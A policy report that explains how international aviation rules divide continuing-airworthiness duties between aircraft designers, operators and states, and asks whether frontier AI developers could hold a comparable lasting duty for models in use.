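# How aviation divides safety duties between aircraft designers and operators, and whether AI developers could hold the designer's share

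## Who is responsible for an aircraft in service

In civil aviation, an aircraft's designer and its operator have different safety duties, which last as long as the aircraft is in service. An airline is responsible for the condition of each aircraft in its fleet. The designer is responsible for the design, which includes collecting defect reports from all operators of that aircraft type and working out how to fix the defects. National regulators oversee both, under standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets for its member states.

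### One cracked bracket

A hypothetical defect shows how the duties connect. An airline in Chile flies an airliner that a Canadian company designed. During an overnight inspection in Santiago, a mechanic finds a crack in a bracket that holds a hydraulic line near the landing gear. The aircraft may not fly in that state, so the mechanic's employer, a maintenance firm, replaces the bracket and signs a release certifying that it did the work properly, and the aircraft is back in service by morning.

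The airline still has to report the crack, to the Chilean regulator and to the company in Canada, and the maintenance firm has a reporting duty of its own. In Canada the designer's engineers search their records and find five similar cracks, from five other airlines, all on aircraft with more than 20,000 landings behind them. They redo the stress calculations and conclude that the bracket is too thin. They send the Chilean airline advice, warn the other airlines, and give the Canadian regulator their findings and a proposed remedy: an inspection of every such bracket soon, and a thicker bracket later. (Under the EU rules that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes, a report of this kind must go out within 72 hours of someone recognising a possible unsafe condition.)

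If the Canadian regulator agrees that the condition is unsafe, it makes the remedy compulsory and sends the order to every country where aircraft of that type are registered. Each country either adopts the order or assesses it and decides what to do. A few weeks later, a mechanic in Norway inspects the same bracket on another aircraft without knowing what happened in Santiago.

The third edition of ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014), which gives guidance to states, describes this whole route. It also explains that Canada knows where to send the order because any country that enters an aircraft on its register for the first time has to notify the country that oversees the designer.

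### The actors

The parties in the story have formal names. The table lists one duty ICAO assigns to each of them and to the factory, which was not in the story.

| Actor | Who it is | In the example | One duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate holder | The organisation, usually the manufacturer, that holds the approval of the design | The Canadian company | Investigates defects in the design and proposes the remedy |
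| Production organisation | The company that builds aircraft to the approved design | The Canadian company's factory | Checks that each finished aircraft conforms to the design |
| Operator | The company or person that flies the aircraft | The Chilean airline | Keeps each of its aircraft airworthy |
| Maintenance organisation | The firm that inspects and repairs the aircraft | The mechanic's employer | Certifies the work it has done |
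| State of Design | The country with jurisdiction over the type certificate holder | Canada | Sends mandatory safety information to the countries where the type is on the register |
| State of Registry | The country on whose register the aircraft stands | Chile | Makes certain that aircraft on its register stay airworthy |

One company often holds both the type certificate and the production approval, but the duties remain separate because a fault can come from either the design or the manufacturing. In the bracket example, the six cracks could come from a thin design or from a batch of bad metal. A production organisation working under an agreement with the designer needs procedures for telling the designer about any product that left the factory with a possible deviation from the design, and for investigating with the designer whether the deviation could be dangerous. The evidence therefore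 reaches the type certificate holder in either case. If the factory were in another country, that country would be the State of Manufacture, and it would need an agreement with Canada that gave the factory access to the design data and committed the factory to helping assess reports from service.

When an airline leases an aircraft registered abroad, the country responsible for the aircraft, called the State of Registry, may have no everyday contact with the people flying it. Since 1997, an amendment to the international aviation treaty, Article 83 bis, has let the State of Registry transfer some of its functions to the country where the operator is based. The transfer applies to states that have ratified the amendment.

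### A certificate for the design and a certificate for the aircraft

With a type certificate, a state records what the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller consists of and confirms that it meets the state's own airworthiness requirements. This definition comes from ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), which is Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO. Since 26 November 2026 the definition has also included remote pilot stations, the equipment from which a pilot flies an unmanned aircraft. The approved design consists of drawings, specifications, reports and other documentary evidence. Before approving it, the state requires whatever inspections, ground tests and flight tests it considers necessary. It must also withhold approval if it knows or suspects that the aircraft has dangerous features, even if no written requirement guards against them.

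A certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft, identified by its registration marks and serial number. The State of Registry issues the certificate, or accepts another state's as equivalent, on evidence that the aircraft complies with the design requirements. Every aircraft on an international flight must carry one. Other countries must recognise it if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. The certificate stays valid only if the State of Registry keeps checking the aircraft, through periodic inspections or an equivalent system.

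Under Annex 8, an airworthy aircraft must match its approved design and be fit to fly safely. An aircraft in perfect repair is therefore not airworthy if someone has fitted a part that the design does not allow, and neither is one built exactly to the design if a bracket has since cracked. A bracket that is too thin but has not yet cracked is a harder case, because a mechanic can inspect it and find nothing wrong. Only someone with the stress calculations and the six reports would know that it is likely to crack.

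The approval of a design also depends on assumptions about the people who will fly it. Annex 8 requires a design to be free of unsafe features under "anticipated operating conditions", which exclude extremes that crews can effectively avoid by following operating procedures. A designer may therefore count on an operator to stay within certain limits, and each aircraft must come with a flight manual or other documents stating them. On the certificate of airworthiness, the state likewise declares that it considers the aircraft airworthy "when maintained and operated" in accordance with the rules and those limits.

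### How the Chicago Convention places the duties

The Convention binds states, not companies. ICAO adopts standards and publishes them as Annexes to the treaty. Each state then writes the standards into its own law, which manufacturers and airlines must obey. A state that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its rules differ, and other states can then decide whether to admit its aircraft.

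Annex 8, on airworthiness, places duties on the State of Design and the State of Registry. According to ICAO's summary in the manual, the State of Design must have a system for receiving defect reports on larger aircraft, deciding whether action is needed, and developing and publishing that action. It must send the information it has found necessary for safety to every State of Registry that has notified it of an aircraft of the type. This information usually takes the form of an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The State of Registry must ensure that defect reports reach the type certificate holder, and must act on the safety information it receives. It can delegate some of this work to other organisations or states, but it keeps overall responsibility, even if the type certificate holder goes out of business and no State of Design is left.

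ICAO's *Operation of Aircraft* (2022), the part of Annex 6 that covers commercial air transport by aeroplane, requires the operator to keep each aeroplane airworthy and not to fly it after maintenance without a signed release. The operator has two further duties for aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms, about the weight of a small commuter turboprop. It must assess its own experience of maintaining and flying the aeroplane and report to the designer anything that bears on airworthiness. It must also obtain information and recommendations from the designer, who holds the type certificate, assess them, and carry out the actions it considers necessary under a procedure acceptable to the State of Registry.

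The two Annexes leave a gap, which Brazil described in a working paper for ICAO's 2022 assembly, *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)*. The State of Design must give other states the mandatory information, but operators also work from manuals and from service bulletins, in which the designer recommends an inspection, repair or change. Brazil said that operators get these other publications only on commercial and contractual terms, though many States of Registry make them compulsory. An airline can therefore be legally required to follow a document that no state has an international duty to supply. National law closes some of this gap. In the United States, the holder of a design approval must make its maintenance instructions, including changes to them, available to every owner of the product, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's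 page *Continued Operational Safety*.

### Why the duties are split

The designer has the engineering data. For larger aircraft types, ICAO expects the type certificate holder to have the design and certification data, and to be competent to use them, for as long as the type is in service. An airline's manuals explain how to inspect a bracket and when to replace it, but they don't contain the calculations behind its thickness. Without those calculations, nobody can say whether a bracket with a two-centimetre crack will last another thousand flights.

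The designer also receives reports from the whole fleet, and ICAO says this puts it in the best position to recommend a solution. Suppose 30 airlines fly 600 aircraft of the type, and each of the six cracks occurs at a different airline. Then 24 airlines have never seen a cracked bracket, and the other six have each seen only one, which could easily be due to chance or a careless repair. The pattern of high landing counts appears only when someone compares the six reports.

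The designer does not control an aircraft in service. The operator decides how many flights it makes in a day, who repairs it, and whether it departs with a known fault. The operator can also act on a single aircraft immediately, without waiting for anyone to analyze the type. It would make little sense to hold a designer in Canada responsible for a missed inspection in Santiago, or to ask thirty airlines to redo the same stress calculation.

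The same reasoning applies between regulators. A State of Registry may issue its own mandatory requirements, but ICAO advises it to go beyond those of the State of Design only for urgent safety reasons and only if it is able to develop them, and to consult the State of Design first where possible. A drawback of this arrangement is that designers and operators depend on each other's honesty as well as competence, because the designer knows only what operators report and most operators cannot check the designer's conclusions.

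### "Continued" and "continuing"

The literature uses two nearly identical terms for different duties. In *Continued vs. Continuing Airworthiness*, an article for the Airbus safety company Airbus Protect, Machita (2025) uses "continuing airworthiness" for keeping individual aircraft safe, which is the operator's job, and "continued airworthiness" for keeping the type safe, which is the job of the manufacturer and the authorities. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, draws a similar line in its entry *Continuing Airworthiness*. It takes "continued" from a British military glossary, where it refers to the upkeep of a type design, and "continuing" from EU law.

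Other bodies ignore the distinction. The FAA calls the maintenance instructions that a designer must supply "instructions for continued airworthiness", while ICAO calls them "instructions for continuing airworthiness". The choice of word can change who appears to be in charge. According to SKYbrary, the State of Design has ultimate responsibility for "continued" airworthiness, whereas according to ICAO's manual, the State of Registry has ultimate responsibility for determining the "continuing" airworthiness of its aircraft. These statements are compatible if the first is about the aircraft type and the second is about the individual aircraft.

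ICAO uses the broader term "continuing airworthiness" for all the processes that keep an aircraft safe to fly and in compliance with its requirements throughout its life, including the designer's work as well as the operator's. From here on, this report uses the term in that sense and keeps "continued" only in the American name "Instructions for Continued Airworthiness".

### The counterpart in AI

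A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. A deployer uses the model under its own authority, as a bank does when it builds one into its customer service. A downstream modifier alters a model that another company developed, for instance by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new data. Everyone who uses a hosted model reaches it through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run a copy that isn't listed on any register. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the bank knows what the model is doing for its customers. Knowledge is divided in roughly the same way between the Canadian designer and the Chilean airline. An organisation that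 knows a design in full and is responsible for its safety is called a design authority. Could a frontier developer be the design authority for its models, receiving defect reports, working out fixes and getting them to every deployer for as long as anyone runs the models?

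## Holding a design approval for as long as the product is used

Before approving an aircraft, a regulator has to ask whether the company behind it can look after the design for thirty or forty years. The EU checks this directly under Part 21, its rules for certifying aircraft. An applicant for a type certificate must normally hold a design organisation approval, which goes to companies that have shown they have the people, procedures and internal checks for the work. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, which prints the rules alongside the agency's guidance, lists exceptions for light aircraft. Their designers may instead agree a set of procedures with the agency, and for the lightest types the agency need only accept the plan for certifying that one product. The US regulator, the FAA, examines the organisation less. Any interested person may apply for a type certificate, and the FAA mostly scrutinises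 the design.

### Getting the certificate

The applicant proposes a certification basis, the list of requirements its design has to meet, and a way of showing that the design meets each one. It also estimates how likely it is that a failure to comply would go unnoticed and how much harm that would do, and uses these estimates to suggest how closely the agency should check each part of the evidence. An application for a large aeroplane is normally valid for five years, and a company that takes longer generally has to accept a more recent set of requirements.

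The company then runs tests, and before each one it verifies that the test article matches the proposed design. If the tested bracket is thicker than the one in the drawings, for example, the result doesn't show that the thinner bracket is strong enough. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine has to fly for at least 300 hours under conditions close to routine service. At the end, the company declares that it has shown compliance and that it knows of no feature that would make the product unsafe.

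Besides the design itself, the certificate includes the operating limitations and the instructions for continued airworthiness.

### Keeping it

A European type certificate has no expiry date. It remains valid as long as the holder complies with Part 21, unless the holder surrenders it or EASA revokes it. Because the holder must keep meeting the eligibility conditions, a manufacturer can't deliver its last aircraft, dismiss its design engineers and keep the certificate. For large aeroplanes, EASA also requires the holder to keep checking its assumptions about metal fatigue against service experience throughout the aeroplane's operational life.

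The holder has to keep its records just as long. These include the drawings, the test reports, the evidence of compliance and, under EASA's guidance, reports of defects in service. Factory records showing that a particular part conformed to the design need to be kept for only three years. An engineer investigating the cracked brackets may need a stress calculation that a colleague made decades earlier. Under the guidance, records should therefore stay legible, be protected against undetected changes, and cover suppliers' work as well.

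A holder may hand these tasks to another company if it can show an agreement that ensures its obligations are properly met, but it remains responsible for them. It may also transfer the whole certificate, along with the records, to a new holder that is able to take on the duties and has demonstrated its capability as a first-time applicant would. American holders can also transfer a certificate or license it to others. An American certificate remains in effect until it is surrendered, suspended or revoked, or until an end date set by the FAA.

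### Concorde and the orphans

Concorde is the best-known case of a designer ending support for an aircraft. Airbus had inherited responsibility for it from the French and British companies that developed it. By 2003 British Airways and Air France owned twelve Concordes between them, not all of which were flying. That April both airlines announced that they would retire the type, citing weak demand and rising maintenance costs, and Airbus said it would end its support. Air France stopped passenger flights in May and British Airways in October.

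Regulators had cleared Concorde to return to service in 2001, after modifications that followed the crash near Paris the year before, and had not grounded it since. Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic offered to buy the British fleet, but British Airways refused. To keep the aircraft flying, a new owner would also have needed a company to analyse defects and revise the maintenance instructions, and the data and engineers for that work were at Airbus. Part of the difficulty was that a design team costs roughly the same whether it supports twelve aircraft or several thousand, and Concorde had only two customers paying for one.

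European regulators call an aircraft an orphan when its type certificate no longer has a holder, because the company either closed or gave the certificate up. An orphan can't keep an ordinary certificate of airworthiness. If enough is known about the design, the European agency can write a special specification for it, and the national authority can then issue a restricted certificate.

The United States is more lenient. Aircraft whose designer has disappeared can often keep their ordinary certificates, and the FAA still issues airworthiness directives for them. Since 2012 Congress has let the agency release engineering data from its files to people who maintain such aircraft, if the design's certificate has been inactive for at least three years and nobody can find its owner. This works tolerably for light aircraft with simple structures but would be a poor way to look after an airliner.

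### Proposals to approve models in the same way

*Certified Safe* (2024), an early attempt to apply type certification to frontier AI, closely follows the FAA's process. A developer planning a training run above a large threshold of computing power would first apply to a new federal regulator, with estimates of what the model could do at successive points in training. During training, the developer and regulator would write a certification basis. The developer would then run the agreed tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them. A successful applicant would receive a "model deployment card" stating the conditions under which it may deploy the model, and a second document containing "instructions for continued safety", a name taken from the aviation instructions.

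The proposal covers the period after deployment in much less detail, in about three of the seventeen pages that describe the process. The developer would repeat capability tests with the newest techniques and report incidents, and the regulator would carry out inspections and could suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate would not need regular renewal, on the grounds that frontier AI advances so fast.

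In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. Outside testers would assess models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a release that failed would be "blocked or reversed".

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework's obligations would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a document with test results at each major release. They would also publish a risk report every six months, covering all the models they serve to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. An independent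 evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review.

The framework is less definite than the essay about stopping a release. It gives lawmakers the options of letting a government agency fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use. The agency might have to go to court to do any of these.

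OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, would give the government less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend mitigations, but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, concluded that the evaluation would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory rules and for shared standards on when development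 should slow or stop. He still pointed to the June blueprint as the way to achieve this.

The table sets these schemes beside the European rules for aircraft.

| Scheme | Who can stop a release | Main duties afterwards | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certification, EASA | The regulator | Investigate defects, keep records, update instructions | The operational life of the product |
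| *Certified Safe* | A new regulator | Repeat tests, report incidents, admit inspectors | While the model is deployed |
| Anthropic | An agency or a court, if lawmakers choose that option | Six-monthly risk reports, outside reviews, incident reports | For risk reports, while the developer serves the model or runs it internally |
| OpenAI | Only the developer | Yearly audits, incident reports, fresh evaluation of some later versions | No stated end |

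Anthropic's half-yearly reports come closest to a continuing duty, and they would give a regulator something to act on long after launch. But they describe the risk a company's models pose, and don't require the developer to find the cause of a fault that a bank has reported or to send every other deployer a remedy. An aircraft designer spends most of its time as a type certificate holder on this kind of work, while all three proposals leave it largely to the developer's discretion.

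### Certifying something nobody can fully specify

A regulator might not be able to certify a model at all, because a neural network can't meet the traceability standard that aircraft software must meet. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes this standard. For the most critical software, every requirement must lead to code and to a test, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts as a defect in the certification, even if it works. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data and billions of parameters, and no engineer can identify which parameters implement a given requirement.

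In one sense a model is better specified than any aircraft, because every copy of its parameter file is identical, whereas two brackets made from the same drawing always differ a little. But while an engineer can calculate from a bracket's thickness what load it will bear, nobody can calculate from a model's parameters how it will answer a question that no one has tried.

Instead of a full description, *Certified Safe* proposes a certification basis that lists requirements, each with a test. The regulator could add special conditions for novel features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. Early versions could rely on general principles. Even so, the proposal rates writing this list as a "deep" challenge, meaning one that needs significant further work before the scheme can succeed. A list of known dangers can omit an important one, and dangers can combine. OpenAI's blueprint has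 the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop them later, together with the companies it is evaluating.

According to Zietsman, aviation's standards bodies are moving away from relying on complete requirements for AI inside aircraft, and towards a complete description of the conditions in which a system will operate, with statistical limits on its errors in those conditions. This suits a system that recognises runways, but a general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its operating conditions, because its customers keep finding new uses for it. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework for writing the instructions that govern an AI system, would apply aviation's discipline to those instructions and have each such document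 state when it stops being valid. He bases this on an aviation rule for software tools, under which a change in the operating environment cancels a tool's approval unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.

The objection seriously weakens the case for a certificate that guarantees safety at release, but it weakens the case for the later duties much less. If tests before release can't establish how a model will behave, more of the assurance has to come from monitoring it in use, and someone with the design records has to be available to interpret the findings. An approval based on weak evidence might be tolerable if strong duties followed it, but the proposals mostly put more weight on the approval than on those duties.

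### The company or the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to companies rather than to individual models, for instance to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research in a year. Its case rests largely on how poorly computing thresholds identify dangerous models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more computation on each answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

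Even how to count a model's training computation is uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation used to produce synthetic training data, or to carry out a failed run that it restarted from an earlier point. They also note that some risks are not properties of a model, such as the risk that an employee sabotages a company's safety systems.

These are good arguments about where regulation should start, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out requirements for particular models within a company-based scheme. Aviation regulates both companies and designs. A company holds the design organisation approval, the type certificate covers a design, and the certificate's holder needs the approval to keep it. Anthropic's thresholds similarly combine a test for the model with a test for the company's size.

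A duty that depends only on the company can end while its product is still in use, so a duty meant to last as long as the product has to be tied to the product. Suppose a developer covered by Anthropic's framework loses customers and cuts its research. Once its revenue and spending fall below the thresholds, it is no longer covered, although thousands of businesses may still be running a model it released two years earlier. In aviation, the duty would stay with the certificate, and the company would have to keep performing it, find a qualified successor or surrender the certificate.

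### Who can afford to enter

Strict approval may also protect already approved companies from competition. They know the regulator, can afford the lawyers, and may lobby for rules that suit them. Two of the proposals come from leading developers, which adds to this concern.

*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small firms as a "shallow" problem. Its process would cover only the largest training runs, which small firms can't pay for anyway, and fees from the industry could subsidise new entrants. Lehane similarly says the rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not entrench incumbents. Part 21 offers some precedent, since the designer of a two-seat aeroplane faces a lighter test of capability than the designer of an airliner. The paper's reply is persuasive about the cost of entry but less so about the years afterwards, because *Certified Safe* itself expects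 the computing cost of a given level of ability to fall steeply. That would either subject many more firms to a fixed threshold or force the regulator to raise it and let capable models through.

The cost of a lasting duty, unlike that of an entry test, would grow with the number of old models still in use, so a company with many of them would pay more than a newcomer with one product. But a small laboratory that wanted to publish a model's parameters and move on would take on a commitment with no end date, and might well decide not to publish.

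### Models without a developer

Developers retire models much sooner than airlines retire aircraft, often within a couple of years. For a hosted model, this solves most of the problem that Concorde posed. Once the developer switches off the servers, nobody can use the model, so it no longer needs anyone responsible for its safety. Deployers have to move to a newer model and retest their products, which is inconvenient and sometimes risky.

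Developers' promises about retired models mostly do not concern keeping those models safe to use. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days because users protested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

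Stored parameters would at least let someone reopen an investigation years later. Neither promise includes keeping the test records or answering questions from former deployers. Anthropic's also ends if the company ceases to exist, which is when an aircraft would become an orphan. The EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer's European representative to keep a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but that period can end while people are still using the model.

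Open-weight models are a harder case because no one can switch off the copies. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies a work "as is" and without warranties. Those terms are normal for open software, but they are close to the opposite of what a type certificate holder accepts. If the developer of such a model went bankrupt, a buyer could acquire its records and owe the model's users nothing. An aircraft without design support can lose its certificate of airworthiness, and its owner then has to stop flying it, but a downloaded model has no equivalent certificate that could be withdrawn.

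*Certified Safe* relies partly on self-interest to deter misconduct by developers. A company that misbehaves over one model risks delay with the next, which is a serious threat in a field where products become outdated within a year. This deters only companies that expect to have a next model. For the others, a regulator would need to obtain what it wanted in advance, perhaps by requiring developers to deposit the parameters, test results and training records at the time of approval. It could then at least do what the FAA does with its files on abandoned aircraft types.

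### The operator as design authority

In nuclear power, the operator holds this responsibility. In *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations throughout their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that a plant's operator establish a design authority within its own organisation. This group of engineers approves changes to the design and makes sure that the organisation keeps the knowledge behind it. The original vendor can remain a "responsible designer" for the reactor or some other part, but the operator has to understand the design well enough to judge the vendor's work. A plant may outlast the company that designed it, and after decades of modifications it may no longer closely resemble any other plant.

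This arrangement would appeal to someone running an open-weight model whose developer has gone, because somebody would still hold the job. But it depends on the vendor handing over what it knows. An open-weight release usually consists of the parameters, some code for running them and a description of the model, often without the training data or full test records. A hospital with a downloaded model could test it on its own cases and stop using it for the ones it gets wrong. It could not trace an error back to the data that caused it, and is unlikely to employ anyone to try. A cloud company that serves the same model to thousands of customers is better placed, because it has engineers and could compare faults that each customer sees only once.

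## What operators and maintenance organisations must do, and who operates an AI model

An airline needs to know the condition of every aircraft it flies, including which faults are waiting for repair, which parts are near the end of their permitted life, and who signed for the last piece of work. It doesn't need to understand an aircraft's design as thoroughly as a nuclear operator has to understand its plant. In EU law, Part-M covers the work each aircraft needs, Part-CAMO the organisation that manages that work, and Part-145 the maintenance firms that do it.

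### Responsibility for each aircraft

Under EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, an airline must ensure that each of its aircraft takes off only if it is airworthy, its emergency equipment works or is clearly marked as not working, its certificate is valid, and its maintenance follows an approved programme. The duty is the same whether the airline owns or leases the aircraft. For a private aircraft, the owner is responsible, or the lessee if named in the registration document or the lease.

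American law is similar. The owner or operator is "primarily responsible" for keeping an aircraft airworthy, including complying with airworthiness directives, according to Rotate Pilot's copy of the federal rule, *14 CFR 91.403*. Under the airline rules in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, an airline may arrange for someone else to do the maintenance, but this "does not relieve" the airline of its responsibility.

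Under Part-M, whoever performs maintenance is responsible for the tasks performed. If a maintenance firm fits a new bracket with the wrong bolts, the firm is responsible for that mistake and the airline is responsible for flying an aircraft that isn't airworthy, and neither is excused by the other's failure.

### From the designer's instructions to the airline's programme

A maintenance programme lists every inspection, check and replacement an aircraft needs, and how often to do each one. The operator draws it up, mainly from the designer's instructions for continued airworthiness.

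An airliner's maintenance programme usually starts from the report of a maintenance review board, where regulators, the manufacturer and airlines settle the minimum scheduled tasks for the type. The manufacturer adds a planning document and a maintenance manual. The operator combines these documents with the instructions for any major repairs or third-party modifications on its aircraft, and the competent authority approves the resulting programme.

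Two aircraft of the same type can therefore have different programmes. Suppose the designer in the bracket example tells operators to inspect the bracket every 4,000 landings. The Norwegian airline flies between coastal airports, where salt speeds up corrosion, so it decides to inspect every 3,000. Another airline has found no problems in years of inspections and wants to extend the interval to 5,000. Authorities can let an organisation approve many changes to its own programme under an agreed procedure, but not a longer interval for a safety-related task, so this airline has to submit its data to the authority for approval. If the interval is one of the design's airworthiness limitations, which nobody may exceed, only EASA can approve the change.

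Under EASA's guidance, the operator reviews its maintenance programme at least once a year to account for new instructions from the designer and its own experience. Many airlines also run a reliability programme, which uses statistics to check whether the maintenance tasks are working. If mechanics keep replacing the same valve between scheduled inspections, the inspections are probably too far apart.

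### Records and release to service

For each aircraft, the operator records the directives it has complied with, the modifications and repairs made, the current state of maintenance, and any defects awaiting repair. Some parts, such as engine discs, have to be removed after a fixed amount of use. The operator tracks each of these by serial number and records its accumulated use whenever a mechanic installs or removes it. When an order arrives to inspect all aircraft with more than 20,000 landings, an airline with good records can identify which of its aircraft are affected the same day.

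Under the UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, the British version of the European rule, the release that a maintenance firm signs before the next flight covers the work the operator ordered, not the whole aircraft. The firm also can't sign it if it knows of any non-compliance that would endanger the flight. For example, a mechanic who changes a wheel doesn't certify the wing, but if he notices a cracked bracket while he is there, his firm has to tell the operator.

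### What an airline can hand to someone else

An airline can pay other companies to do all its physical maintenance, but in the United States it must still be "directly in charge" of the important work. Its representative needn't stand next to the mechanic but must be available when a decision is needed. The contractor follows the airline's manual, and the airline gives the FAA a list of its contractors, with the work each one does and the street address where it does it. The airline updates the list monthly if anything changes. A European maintenance firm can use subcontractors by extending its own approval to their work. Under EASA's *Part-145*, a subcontractor's employee may even sign the release if the approved firm has assessed and authorised that person.

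Managing maintenance, which means deciding what work an aircraft needs and when, is harder to hand over. An EU airline normally has to be approved as a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) itself, and can't give the job to an independent one. Since 2022, airlines in the same corporate group have been able to share a CAMO, but each airline remains ultimately responsible for its aircraft and must assess whether the shared CAMO has the capacity to do the work.

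An airline can subcontract particular management tasks, but UK CAA's *CAMO.A.205 Contracting and subcontracting* requires the subcontractor to work under the airline's approval. The airline's CAMO should still employ people competent enough to control the subcontractor's standards, and should audit the subcontractor before signing the contract, according to UK CAA's *Appendix II to AMC1 CAMO.A.125(d)(3)*. ICAO similarly requires operators everywhere to employ someone to ensure that maintenance follows the approved manual.

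Under EASA's *AMC1 CAMO.A.300 Continuing airworthiness management exposition (CAME)* and the staffing rules that follow it, an accountable manager has the authority to pay for the work but needn't be an engineer. The managers below should have five years of relevant experience, plus either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification with further training. Another five years of experience can replace the degree or qualification. The organisation works out how many hours its tasks take and plans its staffing accordingly. It also assesses engineers and planners before they work unsupervised. If an airline's CAMO loses its approval, the airline's operating certificate becomes invalid.

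Private owners of simpler aircraft have more freedom and can manage the maintenance themselves. EASA only recommends that they first assess their own competence. They can also hire an independent organisation to manage it, and *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014, Appendix I* (2020) sets the terms of the contract.

### Four ways to run a model

No register lists the operators of AI models. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, excludes only personal, non-professional use. It covers both a bank that sends questions to a developer's servers and a bank that runs a model on its own servers, although the second bank controls far more.

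A more useful test is who has the same powers over an AI model as an airline has over its aircraft. The table shows this for the usual arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can see use | Who can change the version | Who can withdraw access | Who can inspect the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts it | The developer; each deployer sees its own traffic | The developer | The developer | The developer |
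| A cloud company runs it | The deployer and the cloud company; the developer if the contracts allow | The cloud company, using versions from the developer | The cloud company; the developer through its contract | The developer; the cloud company in part |
| A customer runs licensed parameters | The customer | The customer | The developer, by ending the licence and trusting the customer to delete the copy | The customer, within the licence; the developer |
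| Anyone downloads it | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once the copy is out | Anyone, but usually without the training records |

When the developer hosts the model, it has nearly all the powers of an operator as well as those of a designer. It chooses the version, sets the filters around it, watches for misuse and can close accounts. A bank that uses the model is like a tour company that charters an aircraft with its crew, and chooses the destination and passengers but does not control the maintenance. Developers commonly offer versions that stay fixed until retirement, so customers can avoid unexpected changes for a while by choosing one. A customer that asks for "the latest version" can get a different model from one day to the next.

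The aviation split then applies only to the application built on the model. The application consists of the written instructions the model receives, the documents it can search, the software it can operate and the checks on its output. If a software company sells one application to forty banks, the company is the application's designer and each bank is an operator. The model is a component, much like an aircraft engine, which has its own type certificate. Unlike an engine maker, however, the model's developer keeps the model on its own computers and sends only the output to the application.

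A developer that also operates its model can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas an aircraft designer may have to persuade many airlines to do the work. The disadvantage is that no outside operator handles the model. Customers of a hosted model see only its answers, while an airline's mechanics can inspect a part themselves and contradict the designer.

When customers use a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not learn about its failures. As of 2025, Amazon stated in its documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the developers of those models couldn't see customers' prompts. This protects privacy, but if a model makes the same mistake at six hospitals, the developer won't see the pattern unless the hospitals report it, and the cloud company may have no reason to look for it.

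A customer that runs a model on its own machines under a licence comes closest to an airline. Mistral, a French developer, has sold licences of this kind. The customer can keep one version for years, log everything, and test a new version before switching. The developer can offer a correction but can't install it. Someone running an open-weight model has the same freedom without a contract, and the developer may not know about them.

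### What EU law gives deployers and asks of them

The AI Act treats a model and the system built around it as different products. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider. It may also be the system's deployer, as when a hospital builds an assistant for its own staff.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*), but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it took effect. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk,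 a category meant for the most capable models, so a frontier developer can't avoid the duty by publishing its model's parameters.

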